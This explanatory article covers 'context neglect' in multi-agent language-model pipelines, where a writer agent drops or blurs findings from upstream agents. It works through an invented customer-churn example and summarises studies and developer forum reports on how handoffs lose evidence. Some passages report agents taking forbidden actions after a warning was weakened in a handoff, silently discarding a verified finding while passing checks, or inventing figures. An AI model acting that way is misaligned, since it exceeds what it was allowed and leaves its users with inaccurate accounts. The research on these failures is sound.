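# Context neglect in multi-agent pipelines: when a writer agent ignores what earlier agents found

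## What context neglect is, with a worked example

In systems that divide a job among several language models, one model gathers evidence, another may analyse it, and a last one writes the report. Context neglect is a failure in which the last model has the evidence in its input but writes fluent, general text that leaves out the numbers, names and warnings the earlier models supplied. The report looks finished, and readers usually can't tell what is missing.

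### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

An agent is a language model that does one part of a task, using its own instructions, its own input and sometimes tools such as web search. In a pipeline, agents run in a fixed or planned order, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Earlier agents are upstream of later ones, and later agents are downstream. A handoff is the transfer of text or data from one agent to the next.

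Strands Agents' *Agentic Workflow*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, contains a minimal working pipeline of three agents. A researcher agent searches the web and reports its findings in under 500 words. An analyst agent evaluates the sources in those findings and picks three to five key insights, in under 400 words. A writer agent receives only the analyst's text and turns it into a final report of under 500 words. The code hides the intermediate outputs, so the user sees only a few progress messages and then the report.

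Larger systems follow the same plan. *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for market reports with Researcher, Reviewer, Writer and Retriever agents. In some designs, such as NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents and assembles their results, also writes the report. It can neglect findings just as a dedicated writer can.

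Each agent works from its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. The window has to hold the agent's instructions, the task and whatever earlier agents pass on. A writer agent therefore can't draw on the web pages that the researcher opened unless some text about them reaches its window. Developers often want this separation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for its coding tool Claude Code, recommends a subagent for side tasks that would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. The subagent works in its own window and returns only a summary.

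*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes the steps a result goes through before a writer can use it. A tool produces the result, the surrounding software turns it into text and fits that text to a budget, and then a model reads it. If that model computes something worth reporting, it still has to pass that result to whatever writes the final verdict.

### The definition

Context neglect is a writer agent's failure to use delivered findings that the task called for. A finding is one checkable item from an earlier agent, such as a number, a named party, an event or a relation. A finding is delivered if it was in the writer's input when the writer wrote, and flagged if the earlier agent marked it as important, uncertain or a reason for caution.

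Context neglect is a failure of utilization, meaning that an agent receives information but does not use it correctly. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish utilization from sufficiency (whether a message format can carry the information needed for the decision) and selection (whether the sender picks out and transmits the relevant evidence).

Their experiments include a case in which utilization failed although delivery was complete. One agent held a table of 1,024 binary entries, and another knew which entry the task required. A compact encoding of the whole table fit into 256 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The final reader, Qwen3.5-27B, therefore had everything it needed, but it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when the table holder first learned which entry to send and sent only that one. It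 also did so with the complete table when the experimenters raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Misreading an encoded table is quite different from leaving a fact out of a report, so the result is only weak evidence about how writer agents behave. But it does show that a model can receive the information it needs and fail to use it correctly, even in a task with one right answer and no prose to write.

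Context neglect has near equivalents under other names in existing lists of multi-agent failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a category called "delegation without integration", which it roughly equates with "ignored other agent's input" in an earlier taxonomy. A checklist in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) separates ignored input from withheld information, where an agent fails to share insights that others need. These near equivalents are broader than context neglect because they also cover cases such as a coding agent disregarding another agent's correction.

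### Six findings and one sentence

The following example is invented, including the competitor, Halden. A subscription business wants to know why it is losing customers. A researcher agent reports findings 1 to 4, an analyst agent adds findings 5 and 6, and all six reach the writer. The writer produces this:

"Based on our analysis, customer retention remains a challenge in a competitive market, and service quality matters."

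| Finding | Trace in the writer's sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8% in a quarter | "customer retention remains a challenge" | Blurred |
| 2. Of the lost customers, 62% were on the Basic plan | None | Dropped |
| 3. Halden cut prices by 15% on 3 April | "a competitive market" | Blurred |
| 4. Support response time went from 5 to 19 hours | "service quality matters" | Blurred |
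| 5. Customers who waited over 12 hours left at three times the rate of the rest | "service quality matters" | Blurred |
| 6. Flagged: the data count 310 accounts twice, so 6.8% may be too high | None | Dropped |

A finding is kept if the final text states it with its detail intact. It is blurred if the text mentions the topic but loses the detail, and dropped if the text doesn't mention it at all. In this example, the writer kept none of the six findings.

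The sentence makes no false claim about customers, prices or support, but it is so generic that it would fit almost any findings about customer losses, even if losses had fallen slightly and support had become faster. The word "remains" also makes a rise of about two thirds in one quarter sound like a long-standing condition.

The manager who has to act on this sentence could match Halden's price cut, hire support staff or change the Basic plan, but she can't tell from the sentence which to choose. If she had the date of the price cut, she could check whether customers began leaving before 3 April. With finding 5, she would have a response time to aim for, or at least a reason to test whether slow support was driving people away. From finding 2, she would know where to look first.

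The flagged finding matters most because it could mean there is no problem to fix. If all 310 duplicates are among the lost customers, removing them from a business with 100,000 customers would lower the loss rate from 6.8% to about 6.5%, which is still an increase from 4.1%. In a business with about 11,500 customers, the duplicates would account for the entire increase. The six findings do not include the size of the customer base, so a manager who saw the warning would ask for it before spending anything, but the writer's sentence gives her no reason to ask.

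Making a warning vague can do as much damage as leaving it out. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is still available after a handoff and whether it still directs what the next agent does. In one of its illustrations, a handoff still mentions a required approval but calls it a formality that should not block the deadline. If the writer in the invented example had added that "figures may be subject to minor revision", the text would have hinted at the double counting, but the manager would still have had no reason to hold off.

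### Four problems that look like context neglect

The writer's sentence does not by itself establish neglect. Other faults can produce much the same text, and they need different repairs.

If the software had failed to pass on the analyst's text, a writer with only the question could have produced the same sentence. According to *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025), a model may respond from general knowledge or guesswork when its prompt lacks the information needed for a correct answer.

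Such breaks are fairly common in working systems. Aradhyula (2026), in *Multi-Agent Synthesis Fix*, describes a system that streamed every agent's results to the user but included only the last agent's response in the final answer, because of a flag in the code. In *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent*, a July 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms a reproducible fault in which the main agent sometimes receives only a subagent's short closing message and not the detailed findings written before it.

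An earlier agent can also lose information before it reaches the writer. *The Hidden Killer in Multi-Agent Systems*, a blog post, describes a main agent that turned an article into instructions for a writing agent and left out the web address where readers could get their credentials. The finished guide looked polished but was useless without the address. The writing agent had not neglected anything, because it never received the address. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of privacy markers, assigns responsibility the same way. If an upstream agent drops the marker, the downstream agent that discloses the fact is acting correctly on what it received.

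A writer agent's output can be vague because the upstream work was already vague, which isn't context neglect. If the researcher had reported only that losses were up and rivals were active, the writer's sentence would be a fair summary. In *Multi Agent Research*, a 2024 GitHub discussion, a user's report had placeholder text under its headings, and someone replied that they suspected no web search had taken place. A writer can still be at fault for presenting weak evidence as strong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the upstream evidence had any substance. Those stages failed to check the findings, but they had no stronger findings to neglect.

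A writer might have invented specifics, such as a claim that losses reached 9% after Halden launched a free plan. That claim has as little to do with the evidence as a generic sentence would. Inventing a claim that no finding supports is different from neglect, which leaves a finding out of the text, but one report can do both, and fluent style hides both. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, found that models wrote smooth, well-matched prose while overlooking cues in the source. In one example, a model said a policy was already in force when the document only recommended it.

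Leaving out some findings to fit a length limit is not context neglect, because the definition covers only findings that the task called for. The three word limits in the Strands Agents tutorial force such choices at every stage. The invented sentence has seventeen words, and so does this alternative: "Losses rose from 4.1% to 6.8%, though double counting may inflate this; support replies take 19 hours." The alternative keeps finding 1, states findings 4 and 6 less precisely and drops the rest. That selection is debatable, but it left out some findings to make room for others. The writer in the example left out all six and used the space for statements that required no research.

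The line is not always this clear, especially when only the final text is available. The tutorial's sample report on quantum computers mentions "limitations in qubit stability and error rates" but gives no error rates. Its source line names IBM and *Nature* but gives no web addresses, although the researcher's instructions require them. The researcher may have found no error rates, the analyst may have cut them, or the writer may have decided that a beginner did not need them. Readers cannot tell which happened because the tutorial does not include the researcher's or the analyst's output.

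### Public reports of the problem

Developers' public complaints have the same gap. The closest match to the invented example is *Orchestrating AI teams*, an undated thread on the forum of the automation company Latenode. A user had built an analyst agent to extract trends and a "CEO" agent to write executive summaries. The analyst supplied raw statistics, but the user said the CEO agent "ignores them and generates generic platitudes". The user also suspected a missing piece in the workflow logic, so the statistics may never have reached the CEO agent. The thread doesn't include either agent's input.

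Earlier output more likely reached the last task in a case Ger describes in *Task fails to retain previous tasks’ output*, on the forum of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Ger had explicitly passed the output of earlier tasks to the last one, which worked most of the time but occasionally used made-up data. A missing connection is an unlikely cause of a fault that comes and goes under unchanged settings, though an intermittent software error could also explain it. Because the last task made up data, Ger's case involves invention as well as neglect. A third user, in *Why instead of detailed reports, agents produce kind of summarized outputs*, had a researcher, a reviewer and a writer produce company reports that came out too short and lacked detail. One reply blamed the changes that every agent makes along the way, which would mean at least some of the detail was lost before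 it reached the writer.

Builders recognise the pattern well enough to use it in practice exercises. In Agent Foundry's *Researcher-Writer Crew*, the learner repairs a pipeline whose writer ignores the researcher's market data and reports made-up figures. In a companion exercise, *Sequential Agent Pipeline*, the researcher produces five findings and the writer's generic summary mentions none. These exercises are not evidence of how often the failure happens. The planted bug in the first exercise is a missing link between the two tasks, which would mean the writer never received the findings. That is uncertain, because the exercise uses a sequential process, which passes each task's output to the next by default, according to CrewAI documentation quoted in a reply to Ger.

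A controlled task in *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) offers a case with a clearer cause. Three agents prepare a configuration file for a software deployment. One agent passes on a verified container image, the packaged software the deployment should run. A second agent, working from different information, specifies another image. The third agent receives both and writes a complete, valid file that passes every outcome check but omits the verified image. It discarded the finding without saying so. Unlike the writer in the invented example, it had a conflicting instruction to use instead.

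## How findings are lost before the writer receives them

A finding can go missing at several points on its way to the writer. The upstream agent may never write it down. Another model, or a length limit, may cut it from the text. The framework, the software that runs and connects the agents, may fail to pass the text on.

### Three faults in the six-finding example

In the invented example of the subscription business, all six findings reached the writer, but three ordinary faults would have left the writer with much less.

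| Fault | What happens | What the writer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring fault | The framework passes on the analyst's text but not the researcher's | Findings 5 and 6 |
| Truncation | The framework keeps only the first 45 words of the combined findings | Findings 1 to 4, then "Customers who waited over 12 hours left at" |
| Lossy summary | A model condenses the six findings into two sentences | "Losses rose to 6.8% after a competitor's price cut and slower support. Some data checks are still open." |

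Because of the wiring fault, the writer receives a warning that 6.8% may be too high but no explanation of what the 6.8% measures. A developer can cause this by connecting the writer only to the analyst, as the Strands Agents tutorial does on purpose. The researcher's findings then reach the writer only if the analyst repeats them.

Truncation removes the end of the text, which in this case is the warning about the first finding. The writer therefore receives four findings that all appear sound.

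The losses in the summary are the hardest of the three to notice because it reads well and touches on most of the topics. It leaves out the 4.1% starting point, the Basic plan and the link between waiting times and departures, and it reduces the warning about 310 accounts to "some data checks". The word "after" also adds an order of events, though no finding shows whether customers began leaving before Halden cut its prices.

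A writer could produce the same sentence about retention being a challenge from any of these inputs. The report would then lack both the findings that were lost earlier and the ones the writer received but neglected.

### What upstream agents write down

Agents record some kinds of information much more reliably than others. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) tested five designs for three-agent teams on mathematics, question-answering and coding problems, and labelled the contents of 41,330 conversations. In teams whose agents revised one another's answers in turn, without assigned roles, more than 92% of messages contained reasoning, but only 0.1% to 1.2% contained verification, meaning a check of the reasoning or the answer. In teams set up to debate, 30% to 44% of messages contained verification. Performance fell significantly when Chun and Ahmed removed either reasoning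 or verification from the messages.

The two models came from the older Qwen2.5 family and were answering test questions, so the percentages may not apply to research pipelines. Still, finding 6 in the example came from this sort of check. If the analyst notices the double counting but reports only its conclusions, no later agent can recover the warning from its report.

### When a conclusion replaces the evidence

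Upstream agents often pass on a rating or a probability instead of the evidence behind it. In Chu and Shen's terms, this is a question of sufficiency. They give an example in which two perfectly accurate reports preserve none of the information the decision needs.

One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. Neither agent knows what the other saw, so each correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. A writer agent that receives only these two estimates can't tell whether the delivery matches the order, but it could if the agents had reported the connector types.

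Chu and Shen call the missing information the reporting loss:

I(Y; U | S, P) = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the outcome the reader must predict, such as whether the connectors match. U is all the evidence the agents hold privately, S is the information they share, and P is the set of probabilities they report, assuming each agent works out its own probability correctly. H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty. The right-hand side is the uncertainty of a reader who has only the shared information and the reports, minus the uncertainty of a reader who has all the evidence. The left-hand side expresses the same amount as how much someone who already had the reports would still learn from the evidence.

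A loss of zero means the reports are enough. In the connector example, the reader with the reports has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss (log 2, or about 0.693 in the natural units the study uses). The reader with the evidence has no uncertainty, so the loss is the full bit.

Reports can be enough when each piece of evidence bears on the outcome separately. In one experiment, three agents had to judge whether a machine was faulty. Each had a reading from a 70%-reliable sensor and the result of a shared inspection. Combining their probabilities, and correcting for counting the shared inspection more than once, gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. But in a harder connector task, which added requirements for capacity and temperature, the combined probabilities were right in only 44 of 60 cases, while a reader that received the specifications themselves got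 all 60 right. The two Qwen models had reported their individual probabilities without error, so the format caused the mistakes. Over nine further settings, the formula predicted the penalty for Qwen3.5-27B to within 0.020 units.

Findings 1 and 6 in the subscription example depend on each other in a similar way. If the upstream agents pass on only "churn risk: high" and "data quality: moderate", both ratings may be fair, but the writer can't tell from them that 310 duplicate accounts might explain the entire increase.

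### Choosing what to send

An agent that passes on evidence still has to choose what to include, often without knowing what the next agent will need. Chu and Shen call this "selection" and test it with a lookup task. One agent holds a maintenance manual of 16 or 64 entries, each stating whether a particular error code requires service. Another agent has the error code to look up. Their messages can total at most 64 tokens.

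When the manual holder had to send entries without seeing the code, the final reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the code sent it first and the manual holder replied with the matching entry, the reader answered all 100.

Even the 74 is inflated, because the right entry was sent in only 29 cases and the reader had to guess between two possible answers in the rest. In that condition, a fixed rule chose the entries and sent as many as would fit. When language models chose the entries, they sent fewer, and the right one was included in only 19 cases with Qwen3.5-27B and 10 with Qwen3.5-9B.

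Asking first helps because it saves room. In a manual of 64 entries, six bits are enough to identify an entry and one more gives the answer. Without the question, a message that reliably covers every possible question has to grow in proportion to the manual. Asking gains nothing when there is plenty of room. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fit and the reader again scored 100 out of 100. Asking also takes more computation (for Qwen3.5-27B, about 12,200 tokens per case, compared with 4,700 without it) and adds a step that can fail. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from another family, left the code out of 32 of its 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with the question step (35 correct) than without it (37).

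A badly set limit can do the same damage in a conversation. When agents took turns in the harder connector task, the first speaker was limited to 21 tokens and advised to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19 tokens. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 transcripts with Qwen3.5-27B and from 46 of 60 with Qwen3.5-9B. The two models gave 17 wrong answers in total, all in cases where a needed fact was missing, and each model answered its own failed cases correctly once it had the complete facts.

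The researcher agent in the subscription example is in the same position as the manual holder. Unless someone tells it that the manager is choosing between a price cut and more support staff, it has no particular reason to keep the date of Halden's price cut when space runs short.

Chu and Shen's test with the 1,024-entry table, described earlier, allows a rough comparison between incomplete delivery and poor use of what arrives. When a 64-token limit cut the table short, Qwen3.5-27B answered only 18 of the 25 cases correctly. Delivering the full table raised the score to 22, and the larger reasoning allowance raised it to 25, though 25 cases are too few to conclude much from the proportions.

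### Orchestrators that leave things out

In many systems the orchestrator decides what information every other agent receives. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make that decision. Each of its 110 scenarios lists two to six agent roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model either assigns the pieces to the roles or writes the instructions for each role. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%.

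One misplaced piece fails a whole scenario, so these pass rates make the problem look worse than it is. The omission rates are more useful. Each scenario has a piece of shared background that several roles need. Depending on how the team was organised, the models left it out for 12% to 39% of the roles that needed it to produce work and 17% to 45% of those that needed it to review work. Sun and colleagues suggest that models mishandle shared background because it does not belong to the one role whose task looks most closely related. The models also gave roles an average of about 2.2 pieces per scenario that they did not need.

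A data warning is shared background in this sense. The analyst needs to know about the double counting to do the arithmetic, and the writer needs to know about it to qualify the result. An orchestrator that treats the warning as relevant only to the analyst will leave it out of the writer's instructions. Sun and colleagues scored only the instructions and did not run the agents, so they could not measure how often such an omission would have spoiled the final work.

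*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build working software agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and reviewing documents for policy violations. In the paper's own test system, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user and then writes instructions for a coding agent, which sees only those instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost. A paraphrased field name is useless because other software looks for the exact name.

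The problem was worse in weaker models, which struggle with long inputs, and the strongest models did not have it. On the compliance-review task, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and at most 27.0% in the system with the separate coding agent. Field names lost in the handoff probably explain little of that gap, because Claude Opus 5 was the strongest model in the test. Srivastava and colleagues also point to higher token use in Claude Code and to vendors tuning their models to their own tools.

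### Summaries of summaries

In a long pipeline, an agent often summarises text that is already a summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separates the harm of summarising repeatedly from the harm of summarising once.

The experiment uses 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a player has to set two dials to match the state of two lamps and then press buttons in the right order, but nothing on the screen explains this. Scores run from 0 to 5. All six models scored at least 4.6 on average when they received the rules in a note of up to 300 characters, so a short note can hold everything a player needs. The question is whether agents can write such a note for one another over eight rounds of play. These are the results for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where it lost most:

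| What the agent has at the start of each new round | Mean score, rounds 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the full record of all earlier rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record itself, given to a new agent | 4.29 |
| Its own full history, as the same agent plays every round | 4.24 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 2.59 points. The last two rows are practically equal, so replacing one agent with another has practically no effect. Cutting the record to 300 characters once loses 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note loses another 1.82, or 70% of the gap. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, each on its own ten worst games. Over all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol lost much less, 0.64 points, and writing from the full record recovered 0.39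 of those points.

Changing the note writer's instructions did little to improve the score. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note raised the score only to 1.98, and asking for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points lowered it to 1.57. Allowing up to 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

A fact that was correct in one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The chain usually preserved conclusions but rarely reached new ones, because the observations that would have supported them had already been lost.

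For a research pipeline, this suggests that plainly stated findings such as the 15% price cut may survive several handoffs fairly well. Finding 5, that customers who waited over 12 hours left at three times the rate of the rest, is easier to lose because the analyst needs each customer's waiting time and a record of who left to discover it. If the researcher passes on only the average response time, the analyst can't make that comparison. However, Liu's games are small and artificial, and he does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

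### Repeated editing

Agents can also damage a document that nobody asked them to shorten. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back in date order, which should reproduce the original ledger. Each edit took place in a fresh session, and the researchers compared the content with the original after every pair.

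After 20 edits, the average model had lost about half of its score for matching the original, and the three leading models had lost about a quarter. The decline was gradual. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after twenty. Giving four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

According to IT Brew, weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly corrupted it. Corruption is harder for a writer agent to detect. A deletion may shorten the document, which a word count could reveal. But if an upstream agent changes a support response time from 19 hours to 9, the finding still looks complete, and the writer will report the wrong figure even if it neglects nothing it was given.

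Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification of the study, describes the experiment as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce such errors with checking steps and specialised tools. Most reporting pipelines also have far fewer than 20 steps. But Laban and colleagues found measurable damage in every model after only two edits, and a finding passed from researcher to analyst to writer is rewritten about twice.

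### How warnings lose their force

A handoff can also weaken a warning, as with the required approval that became a formality. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* measures how often this happens, using invented office requests that each have an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval. A reviewer agent with full information correctly identifies the condition. A model then writes a handoff, and an executor agent, which can't see the full policy, chooses an action. In the main experiment of 1,296 runs, the researchers varied how the handoff was written.

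| How the model writes the handoff | Warning still binding | Executor chooses a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the warning over directly | 100% | 0% |
| Summarises it over several steps | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Summarises it in a way meant to keep the warning's structure | 72.2% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 23.6% | 33.3% |
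| Presents the matter as a consensus | 65.0% | 25.0% |

A warning in these tasks has four parts: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative. Summarising over several steps lost or weakened the instruction to stop in 86% of handoffs and the condition in 74%. When the condition survives without the instruction, the next agent may note it as a caveat and then disregard it.

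Dissent can also be lost when a handoff repeats several assurances that the risk is low, because the reviewer's objection then looks like a leftover doubt within a general agreement. In one illustration, an expired exception for a different case became a precedent for going ahead. In the subscription example, the analyst's warning is the only objection to the 6.8% figure. A handoff stating that "the agents agree losses rose sharply, with minor questions about the data" would mention that warning but make it seem unimportant.

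The researchers also took 64 handoffs, most of which had lost the warning's force, and restored all four parts. The executor then recognised the warning in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. This helps to show that the handoff was at fault, not the executor. In a separate comparison, restoring only the instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while restoring only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. For the writer in the example, "do not publish the 6.8% figure until someone removes the duplicates" would therefore probably work better than only stating that duplicates exist.

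How often the executor took forbidden actions depended partly on its instructions, which were to trust the handoff and not to let caveats stop it. When the researchers told it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs it read were still defective. Any other agent that read those handoffs would still have received the weakened warning.

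## How much of the collected evidence reaches the final report

When a fact is missing from a report, the report alone doesn't show whether the system failed to find it or found it and left it out. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *DRBench Pro* by applying the same checklist to the material that seven models retrieved and to the reports those models then wrote. Of the checklist items that the retrieved material fully covered, 47.0% were not fully covered in the reports.

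In this test, one model did both the searching and the writing within a fixed workflow, so the result describes a single research loop rather than a pipeline with a separate writer agent. The comparison also counts everything the model retrieved, some of which may not have been in its input when it wrote. Some of the 47.0% could therefore be evidence that was lost before the writing step, rather than evidence the model received and ignored.

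### One checklist, applied twice

Huang and colleagues built their checklists from Wikipedia. They started with a main article and followed links to related articles up to three links away. Each link they kept became one checklist item, asking whether a text states how the two linked subjects are related.

One of the main articles is about roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. An item one link away is that *Beneath Apple Manor* came before *Rogue*, the 1980 game that gave the genre its name. An item two links away is that *Beneath Apple Manor* was one of the first video games to use procedural generation, in which a program builds the game world by rule. An item three links away is that procedural generation used preset starting values, called seeds, to produce very large worlds. A report by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research included the game and its use of procedural generation but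 not the seeds.

The full benchmark has 144 research requests and 44,102 items, or about 306 items per request. The models see only the request, which describes broad themes without listing the items. For the retention test, Huang and colleagues used 24 requests and gave all seven models the same frozen copy of Wikipedia, search tools and budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Only "satisfied" counted, so an item that a report covered only vaguely was counted as lost, as if the report had left it out.

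These are the shares of fully covered items that each model kept. The report lengths are averages over all 144 requests.

| Model | All items kept | One link away | Two links away | Three links away | Report length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6% | 88.1% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.7% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 35.4% | 1,995 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 32.8% | 1,477 |
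| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 1,380 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0% | 84.1% | 49.6% | 30.1% | 1,599 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 66.5% | 48.4% | 22.9% | 630 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4% | 66.3% | 28.8% | 16.0% | 859 |

Every model kept less of the material that was further from the main subject. Distant items aren't necessarily more detailed, since an exact figure can be about the main subject and a remote fact can be very simple. But distant items tend to explain or qualify something closer to the subject, as the seeds explain how procedural generation could produce such large worlds. If the pattern carries over to the subscription example, the writer agent would be more likely to drop finding 5 than the loss rate, because finding 5 concerns waiting times, which relate to the losses only through support.

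The loss is hard to see from the topics a report covers. Huang and colleagues also scored the retrieved material and the reports out of 100 for breadth, based on how well they covered the main research directions. DeepSeek V4 Flash's breadth score fell only from 49.4 to 44.4 between retrieval and report, although the model lost 43.5% of its fully covered items. A direction earns partial credit when only some of its items are present, and facts the model supplied from its own knowledge also count.

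Models that retrieve similar material can differ in how much of its breadth they keep when writing the report. Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max retrieved material with breadth scores of 52.9 and 49.4 and nearly equal scores for depth, which measures how far a text follows chains of related facts. After writing, the breadth score fell to 33.8 for Qwen3.7 Plus and 44.4 for Qwen3.8 Max. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude that Qwen3.7 Plus was the weaker researcher, although it had retrieved slightly broader material.

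Much was missing before any model began to write, though, and that part counts as an upstream loss. The retrieved material scored between 43.3 and 55.0 for breadth, so even a writer that kept all of it would have produced an incomplete report.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, adds some uncertainty. Its agreement with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 items in 12 reports was 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement. That check used finished reports, but retrieved material can draw on dozens of Wikipedia pages and may be harder to grade. If the judge's scores for the retrieved material were too high, the measured loss is too high as well. The items are also relations between encyclopedia subjects, so the test doesn't measure how often a writer drops a percentage, a date or an analyst's warning.

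### How much of the loss is reasonable selection

Some of the 47.0% is surely selection that the task allowed, not context neglect. The requests discourage completeness. One, on the history of the temperance movement, asks for an explanation "without simply listing every organization or figure involved". With about 306 items per request, a 1,200-word report would have roughly four words for each item. Even a model that had retrieved only half of the items would have to omit most of what it retrieved or turn the report into a list.

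Limited space explains the losses much less well for items close to the main subject. Each request has ten items one link away, about 50 two links away and nearly 250 three links away. Ten items fit easily into any of the reports, including those of Gemma 4 31B, which average 630 words, but the models dropped or blurred between 10% and 34% of the one-link items they had found. A good editor might cut one or two of the ten, since the requests describe themes and don't ask for each item by name, but cutting a third is harder to justify. At three links, a loss of 54% to 84% could be mostly sensible editing.

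Huang and colleagues also reran the seven models on 24 requests, giving every model the same 1,200-word target, and measured overall coverage, which combines breadth and depth.

| Model | Words, original | Words, rerun | Coverage, original | Coverage, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
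| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% |

Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by almost half and lost only about an eighth of its coverage, so many of the words it cut had not covered any checklist items. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote about a third more and covered slightly less. The gap between the two models was 13.3 points in the original runs and 9.9 points when their reports were nearly equal in length, so length explains some of the gap, but apparently not most of it.

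The rerun doesn't isolate the writing step because the models also repeated the research, so a change in coverage could come from a different search. Huang and colleagues report no retention figures for these runs. The models also missed the target length by varying amounts, with GLM 5.2 running almost 300 words over.

Comparisons between whole systems show the same pattern and have the same weakness. Grok 4.5 averaged 1,732 words and covered 51.0%, while Perplexity Sonar Deep Research averaged 8,987 words and covered 46.1%. On a request about Horn & Hardart, an American chain of vending-machine restaurants, GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages, wrote 2,214 words and covered 29.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages, wrote 1,372 words and covered 45.5%. Huang and colleagues note that GLM 5.2 spent part of its effort returning to the same sources and expanding contextual discussion. Such background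 leaves less room for findings.

Longer reports sometimes cover more. When DeepSeek V4 Flash ran inside LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open-source research system, its reports grew from about 1,400 to 7,100 words and its coverage rose from 45.4% to 57.1% on the same 24 requests. It also made about 134 successful searches per request instead of 10, so the additional research may explain more of the gain than the added length does.

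The checklist is derived from Wikipedia, so its items may not be what readers want. Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate 72 reports without using the checklist scores as the standard, and the experts tended to prefer reports that covered more. Within each request, their ranking of overall quality agreed closely with the ranking by coverage, with an average correlation of 0.833. This makes it unlikely that the omissions were all good editing, though it doesn't show that any particular omission was a mistake.

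The 47.0% is best read as an upper estimate of neglect in this setting. The losses at one link, between a tenth and a third, are closer to a true failure to use the evidence, though they too include some defensible cuts.

### Ignored input in counts of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to label what went wrong in records of agent runs. The runs covered seven multi-agent frameworks and more than 200 tasks. The category "ignored other agent's input" made up 1.9% of the labelled failures.

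That figure is a share of labels, not runs. A run can have several failures, so the proportion of runs with ignored input could be higher. The study appeared in March 2025, before any of the seven models in the retention test were released, so its figures may not describe current systems. It also doesn't examine report-writing agents separately.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* gives a reason to expect the failure in other kinds of system too. Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, while this paper examines agents that keep their information private and act for different people. Many failures take a different form there or have no counterpart, but the paper's taxonomy classes "delegation without integration", its near equivalent of ignored input, as occurring in both kinds of system.

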